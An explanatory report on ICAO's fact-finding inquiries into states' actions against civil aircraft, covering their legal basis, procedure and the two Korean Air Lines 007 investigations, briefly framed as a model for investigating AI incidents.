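# ICAO fact-finding inquiries into states' actions against civil aircraft, and what an AI equivalent would need

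## How air accidents are normally investigated, and when that fails

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Its 193 member states use it mainly to agree on technical rules for international flights. The country where an aircraft came down, rather than ICAO, normally investigates the accident. But in a few cases where a government came under suspicion, usually because its armed forces had fired on a civil aircraft, ICAO's governing Council has ordered its own inquiry, known as a fact-finding investigation. Augustin (1998), in *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders*, counted four such cases, all shootdowns: a Libyan airliner (by Israel, 1973), a Korean airliner (1983), an Iranian airliner (1988), and two light aircraft (by Cuba, 1996). ICAO opened another inquiry in 2021, after Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight.

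These inquiries could also be a model for investigating AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. A government could be both the natural investigator of such an incident and a suspect in it, the same conflict of interest that ICAO has had to work around.

Three of the aviation cases differ enough to be worth following closely.

On 1 September 1983, local time, a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, off the Soviet Pacific coast. The Boeing 747 had strayed far off its route from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died.

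Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot it down with missiles over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard.

Ryanair Flight 4978 was flying from Athens to Vilnius on 23 May 2021 when air traffic controllers in Belarus told the crew of a bomb threat. The aircraft diverted to Minsk, and nobody died. Belarusian authorities arrested two passengers, the dissident journalist Roman Protasevich and his partner Sofia Sapega (The Moscow Times, 2022). Other governments accused Belarus of forcing the landing.

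### ICAO and its organs

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, created ICAO. Two of the treaty's opening articles are important after a shootdown. Under Article 1, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 3, the treaty applies to civil aircraft but not to aircraft in military, customs or police service, so ICAO's rules cover an airliner but mostly don't cover a fighter that intercepts it.

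All 193 member states sit in the Assembly, which normally meets every three years and elects the Council to run the organisation between meetings. ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028* lists the Council's members in three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states that ensure geographic representation. The Council had 36 members throughout the Ryanair inquiry. It has since grown to 40, as Gibertini (2026) reported in November in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*.

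Representatives on the ICAO Council speak for their governments, so an accused state may have a vote on its own case. The Soviet Union held a seat in 1983 and voted against the first Korean Air Lines inquiry, which the Council approved by 26 votes to 2 with three abstentions. The United States has sat on every Council since 1947, while Iran and Belarus have never had a seat. A state without a seat can attend as an observer when the Council takes up its case, as South Korea did in 1983, but it cannot vote.

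The Secretariat is ICAO's permanent staff, under a Secretary General. Its officials carry out fact-finding investigations and write the reports. The Air Navigation Commission is a separate body of technical experts, nineteen of them according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. Member states nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but they are supposed to act on their own expertise and not for any government. They mainly draft technical standards, but in early 1984 the Council also had them review the Secretariat's report on Flight 007.

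The ICAO Council also adopts ICAO's standards, which it attaches to the Chicago Convention as annexes. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that an annex, or a change to one, takes effect unless a majority of ICAO member states register their disapproval. The annexes bind states, but the decision notes that a state that finds a standard impracticable can depart from it if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

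### The ordinary investigation

Article 26 of the Chicago Convention requires a state to open an inquiry when an accident in its territory kills or seriously injures anyone. ICAO's Council first adopted the detailed rules in 1951 and has revised them many times since. The current edition is *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), and an inquiry under it is called an Annex 13 investigation.

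Annex 13 assigns roles to states according to their connection with the aircraft. The state of occurrence, where the accident happened, leads the investigation. Four others may each send an accredited representative: the state of registry, whose register the aircraft is on; the state of the operator, where the airline has its principal place of business; and the states of design and manufacture, which have jurisdiction over the companies that designed and assembled it. If Ryanair 4978 had crashed in Belarus, Belarus would have led. Poland would have been both the state of registry and the state of the operator, since the Boeing 737 was on the Polish register and a Polish subsidiary of Ryanair was operating it. The United States would have taken part as the state of design and manufacture.

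The leading state has to secure the wreckage and notify the other states involved. It appoints an investigator-in-charge, who is entitled to unhampered access to all relevant material, including air traffic control records and the flight recorders (the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder, often called black boxes). The investigator-in-charge controls the participation of the foreign representatives, who may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the read-out of the recorders and join the discussions about causes. The investigation ends with a final report, which often includes safety recommendations.

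The sole objective of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents. It does not apportion blame or liability, and it has to stay separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding that does. Under the annex's definitions, naming a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault. One practical reason for avoiding blame is that investigators depend on pilots, controllers and engineers telling them what happened, and people who expect their words to be used in a prosecution will say less the next time. For the same reason, the annex restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements and bars investigators from publishing the names of those involved.

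Annex 13 also has fallback rules. If nobody can establish that the accident happened in any state's territory, as with a crash on the high seas, the state of registry leads. If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the work, the state of registry, or failing that one of the other three, may ask in writing to take over. If it gets no reply within 30 days, it can go ahead with whatever information it has. But it does not necessarily gain a right of access to the site, the wreckage or any other evidence inside the other state's borders, so it may have little evidence to work with.

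These arrangements make sense for most crashes, because the state of occurrence has the wreckage, the witnesses and the police, and usually has no more to hide than anyone else. But states follow the rules unevenly. As of July 2022, they had implemented, on average, 57% of what ICAO's safety audits check on accident investigation, the lowest figure for any area, according to a working paper that Canada and several dozen other states submitted to the ICAO Assembly that year.

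### The conflict of interest

That paper was mainly about a different weakness. Its sponsors argued that Annex 13 does not fully deal with cases where a state may have had a part in bringing down the aircraft. If that state is also the state of occurrence, it investigates itself and has reasons to override its investigators' independence, mishandle evidence, drag out the work or keep the proceedings closed. The sponsors added that even without misconduct, other governments may see any step taken by the state leading the investigation as an attempt to play down its own responsibility or blame someone else, and may then ignore its safety recommendations.

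Flight 007 is the clearest example. The Soviet Union told ICAO that it was already conducting an inquiry under Article 26 and asked the Council to wait for the result. It later refused to receive ICAO's investigators, saying that Soviet law did not allow the visit and that neither Article 26 nor Annex 13 provided for one. Its claim to lead was also questionable, because the right to lead depends on where the accident happened, and even in 1993 ICAO could not establish whether the airliner was in Soviet airspace when the missile was fired. Under the fallback rule in today's annex, South Korea would have led the investigation if the accident could not be placed in any state's territory. In 1983 the Soviet military held the radar recordings that might have helped determine the airliner's location.

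The ordinary rules pointed to an Iranian investigation of Iran Air 655, because Iran was the state of occurrence, of registry and of the operator. But an investigator in Iran could not learn from wreckage and control-tower tapes why an American warship had fired. The evidence for that was in the ship's records and its crew's memories, and the United States controlled access to both. ICAO's annex requires any state to hand over relevant information when the investigating state asks for it, with no exception for military records, but it provides no means of compelling a state that refuses. Iran had also lost its own aircraft, so in American eyes it was hardly a neutral investigator.

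The Ryanair case concerned officials more than armed forces. It was not an accident under Annex 13, because nobody was hurt and the aircraft flew on to Vilnius that evening. It was a suspected case of unlawful interference, ICAO's term for acts such as hijackings and false bomb threats that endanger civil aviation. When an accident investigator finds signs of unlawful interference, the annex requires a report to the aviation security authorities of the states concerned, which is of little use if those authorities are the suspects.

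In March 2026 the ICAO Council tried to fix part of this problem by adopting an amendment to Annex 13, applicable from November 2028, with guidance for states that face an actual or perceived conflict of interest. Such a state may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional body, or invite ICAO or third countries to observe. These options make sense for a government that wants others to believe its findings. But the state with the conflict still decides whether to use them, and the Soviet Union probably would not have done so in 1983.

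### What a fact-finding investigation is

A fact-finding investigation is an inquiry that the ICAO Council orders and the Secretariat carries out, outside the Annex 13 system, to establish what happened. The Council's power to order one comes from articles of the Chicago Convention other than Article 26. ICAO has explicitly distinguished these inquiries from Annex 13 investigations. According to the minutes of the Council's December 1992 meeting, when it was deciding whether to complete the Flight 007 inquiry, the Secretary General quoted the Air Navigation Commission's review of the 1983 report. The commission had written that the report "did not constitute an Annex 13 investigation". The report gave the results of an inquiry into the facts and technical aspects of the aircraft's flight and destruction.

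Fact-finding inquiries have a wider purpose than Annex 13 investigations. The Council has wanted safety lessons from them, but it has also wanted to know what a particular government did. According to ICAO's *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022), the Council asked in 2021 for the facts and for an understanding of whether any member state had broken international aviation law. Whether a state broke the law is outside an Annex 13 investigator's role. A fact-finding team can at least assemble what is needed for attribution, meaning a finding that names the person, organisation or state responsible.

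The team is in a much weaker position, however, to obtain evidence. An investigator-in-charge works in their own country, where a national authority backs their requests for tapes or witnesses. ICAO's investigators have no territory, no custody of the wreckage and no power to enter a country without its consent. The Ryanair team consisted of ICAO staff with expertise in aviation security, aircraft operations, air navigation and air law. It visited Poland, Lithuania and Belarus in August 2021 because those governments let it in, and ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation Report* page describes the result as based solely on what countries made available. An inquiry therefore depends heavily on the accused state's cooperation, which has varied widely.

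| Inquiry | Ordered | Reported | Accused state | Did it cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, first inquiry | 16 September 1983 | December 1983 | Soviet Union | No. It refused a visit and sent only a preliminary report of its own |
| Iran Air 655 | July 1988 | November 1988 | United States | In part. It supplied its own military's investigation report |
| Korean Air Lines 007, second inquiry | 18 December 1992 | By June 1993 | Soviet Union, with Russia answering for it | Yes. Russia handed over the flight recorder tapes and military communications |
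| Ryanair 4978 | 27 May 2021 | January 2022, completed July 2022 | Belarus | In part. It received the team, but ICAO did not get all the information it asked for |

ICAO described the states in the Ryanair inquiry as cooperative and forthcoming, but noted in the same paragraph that it had never received some critical information. A government can cooperate with investigators and hand over many documents while withholding the most important ones.

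## The legal authority for an inquiry and how one begins

An accused government can limit what ICAO's investigators learn because the inquiries have a thin legal basis. The Chicago Convention has no chapter on investigating governments. The Council has instead relied on short paragraphs in the Convention's list of Council functions, none of which mentions shootdowns, and on its own practice since 1973.

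### What the treaty allows

Article 54(n) requires the Council to "consider any matter relating to the Convention which any contracting State refers to it" (United Nations, 1948). Any ICAO member, as a party to the convention, can therefore put a complaint before the Council, even if it has no seat there. But the Council only has to consider the complaint, so it could comply by discussing it briefly and taking no further action.

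Article 55(e) allows the Council to investigate, when any contracting state asks, a situation that "may appear to present avoidable obstacles to the development of international air navigation". The Council can then issue whatever reports it thinks desirable. This is the natural basis for an inquiry, although people would not usually describe a missile as an avoidable obstacle to air navigation. Because of the words "may appear", the Council does not have to establish that an obstacle exists before it starts investigating.

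Together, the two paragraphs let a single state force a discussion but not an inquiry. The matter must also fall within the convention, which applies only to civil aircraft. At the 2022 Assembly, one delegation asked why ICAO had never investigated an incident in which an aircraft carrying Bolivia's president landed in a European country. Another replied, according to ICAO's *Report of the Plenary on Agenda Item 28* (2022), that the convention did not apply because this was a state aircraft. Cuba made a related argument in 1996, questioning whether the flights of two light aircraft its air force had shot down counted as civil aviation, but the Council investigated anyway.

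Neither Article 54(n) nor Article 55(e) expressly gives investigators the power to enter a country, compel a witness to talk or seize records, and neither obliges a state to help. The Council has always had to ask. It "urged" the parties to cooperate in 1983 and 1988, and "called upon" states to do so in 2021. In 1983 the Soviet Union argued that neither Article 26 nor Annex 13 provided for a visit by ICAO. That argument was largely irrelevant, because the Council was not acting under either of them, but nothing in Articles 54(n) or 55(e) required the Soviet Union to let the team in. The convention's remedy for this kind of refusal is publicity, through another paragraph of Article 54 that requires the Council to tell member states when a government fails to carry out its recommendations.

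### The Libyan airliner, 1973

ICAO worked out its method after an earlier shootdown. On 21 February 1973, a Libyan Arab Airlines Boeing 727 on its way to Cairo strayed over Israeli-occupied Sinai. Israeli fighters shot it down, and more than 100 of the 113 people aboard died.

The ICAO Assembly met a few days later in an extraordinary session called for other purposes. According to Augustin, it voted 105 to 1, with two abstentions, to condemn Israel's action and direct the Council to have the Secretary General investigate. Israel cast the vote against. Several delegations that supported the resolution were uncomfortable about condemning a state before anyone had investigated.

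Libya, Egypt, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia had also asked for a neutral body to establish the facts. When the Council discussed this on 5 March, its members broadly agreed on a technical inquiry by a group of experts, all from the Secretariat if possible. They agreed less on its legal basis, since ICAO had never held such an inquiry. Some wanted to cite Article 55(e) alongside the Assembly's resolution. Others thought Article 54(b), which obliges the Council to carry out the Assembly's directions, was enough. The United States proposed relying on Article 54(b), and the Council accepted this by 25 votes to none, with two abstentions. France, which abstained, pointed out that future inquiries might take place without a direction from the Assembly.

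France was right. The Council itself ordered each of the later inquiries, so Article 54(b) could no longer serve as the legal basis. Augustin found that members hardly discussed the question in these cases and seem to have assumed that Article 55(e) covered them. The working method stayed the same. Secretariat staff investigate, the Secretary General reports to the Council, and the states involved are asked, but not compelled, to cooperate. The Council had the Libyan report by 4 June, three months after it ordered the investigation.

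### Four requests

South Korea, which had no Council seat in 1983, asked for an extraordinary session of the Council on 2 September, the day after the loss of Flight 007. The Council met on 15 and 16 September. Canada and France called for an investigation under Article 55(e), and most other members wanted one too. The Soviet Union had a rival draft resolution, but the President of the Council treated the two drafts as alternatives and took the Western one first because it had been presented first. Once that draft passed, the Council never considered the Soviet text. Czechoslovakia joined the Soviet Union in voting against the inquiry, while Algeria, China and India abstained. India had supported a full investigation, but it wanted the Council to suspend judgement until the facts were established, and the resolution already described the use of force as incompatible with international norms.

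The resolution, as Augustin reproduces it, cites no article as the authority for the inquiry. The Assembly endorsed the Council's decisions soon afterwards, by 65 votes to 10 with 26 abstentions. The vote put many more governments on record as supporting the inquiry but gave the investigators no new powers.

Iran sent telexes to ICAO on 3 and 4 July 1988 asking the Council to take up the shooting down of Flight 655 urgently. The Council held an extraordinary session on 13 and 14 July. Iran wanted a special commission to examine the legal as well as the technical aspects of the shootdown, but the Council ordered the usual Secretariat inquiry into facts and technical aspects. The United States also favoured an ICAO investigation, so there was little dispute over whether to hold one, but members argued about whether to order it in a formal resolution, as the Council had done in 1983. They adopted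 by consensus a statement by the Council's President as their decision. The President remarked that the form of the decision would make no difference to how ICAO carried it out.

The Council cited no article as its authority for that inquiry either. ICAO supplied a basis four years later, when Iran was suing the United States at the International Court of Justice. In its *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), written for the court, ICAO noted that Iran's request had not mentioned Article 84, the convention's procedure for settling disputes between states. It concluded that the Council must have considered the request under other provisions, in particular Articles 54 and 55. A state can appeal against a Council decision in an Article 84 dispute, but in ICAO's view the convention does not envisage referring the Council's other decisions to the court. On that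 reading, a state that takes the easier route of a request outside Article 84 gives up the chance to appeal to the court.

In December 1992, Russia, which now answered for the accused Soviet Union, invited Japan, South Korea and the United States to a meeting in Moscow. At the meeting, on 8 and 9 December, the four governments agreed to ask ICAO to complete the Flight 007 investigation. According to ICAO's minutes, Russia's representative told the Council that the initiative had originated with President Boris Yeltsin. Each government then wrote to ICAO separately. The Japanese, South Korean and American letters referred to Article 54(n), but the Russian letter did not.

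The omission seems to have had no effect. The President still invited the Council to consider the request under Article 54(n). A reference from one state is enough, and the Council had three. On 18 December it decided to complete the investigation it had begun in 1983. Article 54(n) only obliges the Council to consider a matter, so the authority to investigate presumably still came from Article 55(e) and the original decision.

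Kenya and Saudi Arabia were more concerned that the joint resolution from Moscow referred to the rules and procedures of Annex 13, which give the states involved in an accident formal roles in the investigation. Japan's representative replied that the resolution was only background. The actual requests were in the four letters, which did not mention Annex 13.

After the Ryanair diversion, Belarus was the first state to write to ICAO, sending a preliminary report that treated the event as an act of unlawful interference. Several other states then asked for an investigation. The Council was already in session, so it did not need to convene a special one. It met by video on 27 May 2021, four days after the diversion. The only information before it was an oral report from the Secretary General, issued less than 24 hours earlier, and members had to waive their own rule on notice. According to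 ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2021) for that meeting, the Council decided by a majority, "recalling Article 55 (e)", to undertake a fact-finding investigation.

| Inquiry | Who asked | Legal basis | Council's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan airliner, 1973 | The Assembly, and four Arab states | Article 54(b) | 12 days after the event; basis accepted 25–0, two abstentions |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | South Korea asked for the session; Canada, France and others for the inquiry | None named in the resolution; Canada and France cited Article 55(e) | 15 days after the event; 26–2, three abstentions |
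| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Iran; the United States also supported an inquiry | None named in the decision; ICAO later pointed to Articles 54 and 55 | 11 days after the event; consensus |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1992 | Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States | Article 54(n), in three of the four letters | Nine years after the event; 4 days after the President circulated the request |
| Ryanair 4978, 2021 | Several states | Article 55(e), named in the decision | 4 days after the event; majority |

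### Getting into the room, and voting

A state's request does not go on the Council's agenda automatically. In 1992 the Council had to decide, under its rules of procedure, to add the Flight 007 item to that session's work programme. In October 2021 it did the same for Belarus, which had submitted its own request under Article 54(n) the month before. Both a state under investigation and the states accusing it can use this article.

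The next step is to invite interested states that have no seat on the Council. Article 53 provides for this when a question "especially affects" a state's interests. The Council cited both this article and Rule 32 of its rules of procedure when it invited Iran in 1988 and South Korea in 1992. Transport ministers from Ireland, Lithuania and Poland attended the meeting of 27 May 2021, as did representatives of Belarus. All four states took part again when the Council discussed the resulting report in January 2022 (ICAO, 2022). For the request from Belarus, the Council invited 29 states, including Belarus itself, on the grounds of special interest, according to ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2021) for 25 October.

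Article 53 also bars a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. The Soviet Union voted in September 1983 even though it was the accused state, so the Council evidently did not regard opening an inquiry as such a dispute.

Under Article 52, a decision needs the approval of a majority of the Council's members, not just of those voting. In 2021 that meant 19 of 36, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The Council has not always applied this rule strictly. On the day it ordered the first Flight 007 inquiry, it passed a French resolution on technical studies by 6 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

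The ICAO Council can act by resolution, decision or conclusion. In 1996, when members were again debating which form to use, the President explained that all three were binding as far as implementation was concerned and that ICAO had no policy on choosing among them. Governments still care about the choice because they tend to give a resolution more weight than a decision.

### The task, the team and the money

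After voting, the Council instructs the Secretary General to investigate. Article 55(e) gives the power to investigate to the Council alone, and Augustin points out that nothing in the convention authorises the Secretary General to conduct such inquiries in their own name. The Council's instruction therefore sets the limits of the inquiry.

The wording of the mandate has varied, and it can greatly affect what an inquiry covers. In 1983 the Secretary General was to determine the "facts and technical aspects" of the aircraft's flight and destruction. In 1988 the Council asked for all relevant facts about the "chain of events", which left more room to examine what had happened before the missiles were fired. In the 1996 inquiry into the Cuban shootdown, Cuba wanted the investigators to cover years of flights into its airspace, while the United States concentrated on the shootdown. The UN Security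 Council had asked ICAO to investigate the incident "in its entirety", and the ICAO Council adopted that phrase. The Secretary General's conclusions began with Cuba's complaints about earlier violations of its airspace, on seven dates in 1994 and 1995.

In the Ryanair case the Council went further and asked about breaches of the law. Article 55(e) mentions situations and reports, but not breaches. The Council's duty to report breaches comes from Article 54, and paragraph (k) covers infractions that a state has failed to put right. So the 2021 inquiry gathered material for a decision that the Council would take under Article 54.

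The Council usually sets a timetable too. It wanted the 1983 report during its next session, and got it in December. In 1996 it allowed 60 days. In the Ryanair case, it asked for an interim report before the end of the session then under way, setting out the available facts, the relevant legal instruments and any gaps. The work took much longer, and in October the team was still waiting for material it had requested.

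The Secretary General chooses the investigators. In 2021 she set up the team immediately after the vote, under the Deputy Director for Aviation Security and Facilitation. Using ICAO's own staff is quick and offers some protection against political pressure, because Article 59 forbids them to take instructions from any outside authority and commits every member state not to try to influence them. An accused government may be able to vote on whether the inquiry happens, but it has no right to direct the investigators.

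The Council arranges funding after it orders an inquiry. Under Article 61, it submits an annual budget and the Assembly divides the costs among the member states, but the article does not reserve money for inquiries. In December 1992 the Secretary General gave the Council approximate figures for completing the Flight 007 investigation. According to ICAO's minutes, he said that if members approved it, he would immediately look for ways to pay for it and submit a proposal through the Finance Committee. The Council ordered the investigation before it had settled the funding. This worked for a small team with a narrow task. It would be riskier for a large inquiry, because a government that lost the vote could try to block the inquiry when the budget came up.

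### The mandate objection

When states debated the Ryanair report at the 2022 Assembly, one delegation argued that the fact-finding team had "neither a mandate nor terms of reference". Another answered that the mandate came from Article 55 and that the Council had approved clear terms of reference. ICAO's account of the debate does not name either delegation.

The objection to the mandate fails. The Council's decision of 27 May 2021 cited Article 55(e), explicitly ordered a fact-finding investigation, and assigned the reporting to the Secretariat. Several states had asked for an inquiry, which met the article's requirement for a request. The decision does not mention a team, but the Secretariat could hardly have investigated without assigning people to do it. If any doubt remained, the Council removed it in October, when it recalled its earlier decision, thanked the team and urged states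 to keep cooperating. Belarus had itself received the investigators that August.

The complaint about terms of reference is harder to dismiss on the May text alone. In that text, the Council said what it wanted to know and described the contents of an interim report, but it did not specify how the team should test a recording or protect a witness, or how sure it had to be before stating something as fact. These omissions mattered because the same delegation went on to dispute an air traffic controller's testimony and the authenticity of a recording he had made. The lack of detailed instructions is a reason to criticise how the Council ran the inquiry, but it does not make the inquiry unauthorised.

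A better objection would have been that a single diversion is not an obstacle to "the development of international air navigation". The Council did not explain in May why it thought Article 55(e) applied. But the article requires only that a situation may appear to present such an obstacle, and airlines would have had good reason to avoid Belarusian airspace if controllers there might pass on false bomb threats. Members had also accepted the article as the likely basis for inquiries into single events since 1983.

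### Waiting for a request

By 1998 the Council had never opened an inquiry on its own initiative. Augustin thought it arguably could, because other paragraphs of Article 55 allow it to conduct research into air navigation and to study matters affecting international air transport. These are weaker grounds than a power to investigate, because a government that objected to an inquiry would probably argue that an inquiry is not research.

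In practice, the need for a request is a small obstacle, because any member state can make one, including those on the Council and those that lost no aircraft or citizens. A state can also ask before a disaster happens. Augustin suggests that Cuba could have asked ICAO to look into the flights over its territory before it shot down any aircraft. The requirement matters more when governments take their complaint elsewhere. After Bulgaria shot down an El Al airliner in 1955, Israel went to the UN General Assembly. ICAO received the matter only as a general question about aircraft straying across borders and never investigated the facts.

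That case did prompt the first of several proposals for a more permanent arrangement. In a paper the Council considered in 1958, ICAO's Secretary General raised the possibility of a three-person forum to establish the facts after an intrusion. One member would come from the state whose airspace the aircraft had entered, one from the state of registry and one from a disinterested country. In 1973, Canada argued for a standing fact-finding mechanism that could determine fault quickly. Argentina later proposed a treaty under which the Council could also recommend sanctions and declare whether the responsible state had to pay compensation.

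Augustin saw no need for a standing body as long as the Council kept agreeing to investigate whenever a state asked. This is convincing on how to start an inquiry, because the record since 1973 shows that the Council can act within days or weeks, even over a major power's objections. But the Council's agreement does not help investigators who are refused entry. At the Council's session in September 1983, Japan proposed new rules to address this. ICAO would send a mission after any incident between military and civil aircraft, and the state where it happened would have to accept the team. No such rule was in force when the Soviet Union turned ICAO's investigators away later that year.

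## Korean Air Lines 007: one inquiry without the flight recorders and one with them

ICAO investigated the loss of Flight 007 twice under the same powers, so the case is close to an experiment on how much access to evidence matters. The team had neither the flight recorders nor any recordings from the Soviet military in 1983, but it had both in 1993.

### The flight and the shootdown

Flight 007 stopped at Anchorage to refuel and change crews, and took off again at 13:00 UTC on 31 August 1983, when it was already 1 September on Sakhalin. (All times below are in UTC.) According to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, the aircraft carried 240 passengers, three flight crew, 20 cabin attendants and six more crew members travelling to Seoul. The dead included 105 South Koreans, 62 Americans and 28 Japanese.

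Controllers cleared the crew to fly direct to Bethel, a village in western Alaska whose radio beacon marks the start of the ocean crossing. Three minutes after take-off, the aircraft settled on a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees and held it for more than five hours. It passed 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) north of Bethel and kept moving further from its route. The crew continued to report each waypoint to air traffic control as if they had flown over it.

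At about 16:00 Flight 007 passed south of an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft circling northeast of the Kamchatka Peninsula. The two aircraft were never less than 75 nautical miles apart, but ICAO established in 1993 that Soviet radar operators had plotted only one track. Soviet commanders assumed that the airliner was the RC-135. Fighters from Kamchatka failed to intercept the airliner and turned back at 17:06.

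Other fighters met the airliner as it approached Sakhalin. A Sukhoi Su-15 fired two missiles, and at least one hit the airliner at 18:26:02. The cabin lost pressure within eleven seconds, but the crew kept limited control and responded correctly. Both flight recorders stopped 1 minute 44 seconds after the hit. According to radar data collected by ICAO, the aircraft flew for at least nine minutes in a descending spiral before it struck the sea.

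### 1983: working from possible errors

South Korea, Japan and the United States helped the first ICAO team. The team had the Anchorage radar record of the early part of the flight, the crew's personnel records, and an annotated flight plan from the airline's Anchorage office, supposedly a copy of the one the pilot had marked up and taken with him.

The Soviet Union gave the team almost nothing beyond its preliminary report. It provided no radar recordings, and no recordings or transcripts of what ground controllers had told the interceptor pilots. The investigators, quoted by Augustin, described what remained as "limited hard evidence and facts, circumstantial evidence, assumptions and calculations".

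Without a record of how the crew had steered, the investigators considered several possible errors and whether each could have taken the aircraft to Sakhalin. The two explanations they thought most likely both involved the inertial navigation system (INS), which calculates an aircraft's position by measuring its movement from a known starting point. The Boeing 747 had three INS units. Its autopilot could either follow the route programmed into them or hold a compass heading the pilot had selected.

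One explanation was that the crew had left the autopilot holding a compass heading for almost the whole flight without noticing. The other was that, while the aircraft was parked at Anchorage, someone had entered its starting longitude into one or more of the inertial navigation units with an error of ten degrees, which is more than 500 kilometres at that latitude. These units do not check their starting position against anything outside the aircraft, so the error would have persisted for the whole flight.

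The investigators did not choose between the proposed explanations, although press reports suggested that they had. In December 1983, NZPA-AP's *K.A.L. pilots made error* reported, citing the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, that the crew had probably programmed the wrong starting point. Data from the recorders later ruled out this explanation. The Air Navigation Commission reviewed the investigators' report in early 1984 and found that each explanation left some points unexplained. It could not establish the exact cause of the deviation or substantiate the idea that the crew had strayed deliberately.

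The team concluded that Soviet authorities had assumed the plane was an intelligence aircraft and had therefore not made exhaustive efforts to identify it. The team found no sign that the airliner's crew had known about the fighters. It could not judge how far the Soviet pilots and controllers had followed the international procedures for intercepting civil aircraft, because the Soviet Union held the relevant communications. When the Secretary General presented the report to the Council that December, he said that it was less comprehensive than it might have been because many elements were missing, and that he would issue a supplement if they became available.

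Outsiders could get surprisingly far with the same evidence. Murray Sayle, a journalist who spent much of a year on the case, argued for the compass explanation in The New York Review of Books in 1985. He reasoned by elimination. Nobody had found a plausible set of wrong coordinates that would have led the aircraft to the place where it was shot down, and there was no radio beacon in the area for it to follow. But the place did lie within about 50 miles, allowing for wind, of a magnetic heading of 246 degrees from Anchorage, which was the first heading on the crew's assigned route. A critic replied there that Sayle had refused to consider any alternative to an accident, and pointed out that the crew had reported being on course at Bethel when they were twelve miles away. Neither could settle the matter without the flight data.

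### The recorders in Moscow

The Soviet Union already had much of the missing evidence when ICAO's Secretary General presented his report on 2 December 1983. Its divers had salvaged both flight recorders, some wreckage and a few personal belongings within about two months of the shootdown. According to ICAO, Soviet specialists also recovered some of the recorded information that year. When the Council discussed the report in mid-December, the Soviet representative said that certain ICAO requests for information were "being considered".

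The Soviet government's public account had already changed once. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident* (Martynov, 1992), a review of the Soviet archives, traces its statements day by day. On 1 September, Soviet embassies described an unidentified aircraft that had ignored the fighters and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. The next day's official statement added warning shots with tracer rounds but still did not mention the shootdown. The government did not admit until 6 September that an interceptor had carried out an order to "halt the flight", and then blamed the United States for sending a civil aircraft on an intelligence mission. It had also promised to tell Japan the results of its search at sea.

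According to Sayle's *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993), the tapes spent much of the following decade in the secret archives of Soviet military intelligence. The South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story* described almost a decade of cover-up and dated President Boris Yeltsin's release of Soviet reports on the case to October 1992. Yeltsin gave twelve documents, including cockpit transcripts, to South Korean officials and relatives of American victims at a ceremony in the Kremlin. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Hands KAL Data to South Korea, U. S* reported that he called the shootdown "a Cold War catastrophe". In late 1992 South Korea also received a copy of the voice tape and the recorders' armoured containers. Russia kept the original tapes until 8 January 1993, when it handed them to ICAO in Paris.

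### The second team and its evidence

ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993) records that three ICAO staff members and a consultant worked on it full-time, and another staff member and consultant part-time. The Secretary General estimated the cost at US$150,000. Japan covered about 30% of that in cash and air tickets, according to a fax that Britain's representative on the Council sent to London (Evans, 1993, in *Revival of KAL-007 Compensation Claims*). Canada, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States also contributed. Four of these six donors were the governments most closely involved in the event, but they were all watching one another, which made it less risky to rely on their money.

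| Evidence | Source | How the team used it in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Original cockpit voice and flight data tapes | Russia | Read-out in Paris from 11 January; further analysis of the flight data on 15–19 February |
| Soviet ground-to-pilot and command-centre recordings | Russia | Playback of command-centre tapes in Ottawa on five days between 31 March and 30 April |
| Radar map and three original plots, 93 photographs, underwater video from 1983 | Russia | Review in Montreal, with the plots compared against the flight data |
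| Interviews with three divers who had searched for the recorders | Russia | Meeting on 12 February |
| Transcript of the interceptor pilots' radio calls | US National Security Agency | Received at meetings in Washington on 28–29 January |
| Anchorage air traffic control recordings | United States | Certified copies only, as the originals no longer existed |
| Tokyo air traffic control tape | Japan | Playback in Ottawa |
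| Interviews with two crew members of Flight 015, which flew to Seoul the same night | South Korea | Visit of 4–7 February |

ICAO had no laboratory for reading the recorders, so it arranged with the French government for experts at the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents, France's accident investigation agency, to do the work under ICAO's direction. In an interim report that March, ICAO (1993) noted that representatives of Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States had observed the whole decoding process and taken an active part in it. This made it much harder for any of the four to claim later that someone had altered the tapes in Paris.

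After visiting the United States and South Korea, the team went to Japan on 7–10 February and Russia on 11–13 February, where it met defence and aviation officials. On 16–18 March it met engineers in Seattle from Boeing and from Litton, which had made the INS. The team discussed its findings and supporting technical material with the four governments in Montreal on 18 and 19 May, while it was still finishing the report. South Korea then asked for a simulation of the flight, which took place at Korean Air's facilities in Seoul on 1–4 June, according to ICAO (1993). The team had already drafted the report by then, so the simulation could only check its conclusions.

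### Whether the tapes were genuine

Because the Soviet military had held the tapes for more than nine years, the team had to consider whether someone had altered or replaced them. The voice tape had mineral deposits consistent with salt water, and its damage matched that on the recorder's tape mechanism. ICAO found only one splice in it, the one that had originally joined the tape into a loop. The data tape had several splices, including one on either side of the last data. ICAO noted that such tapes often break near the reels in a violent impact.

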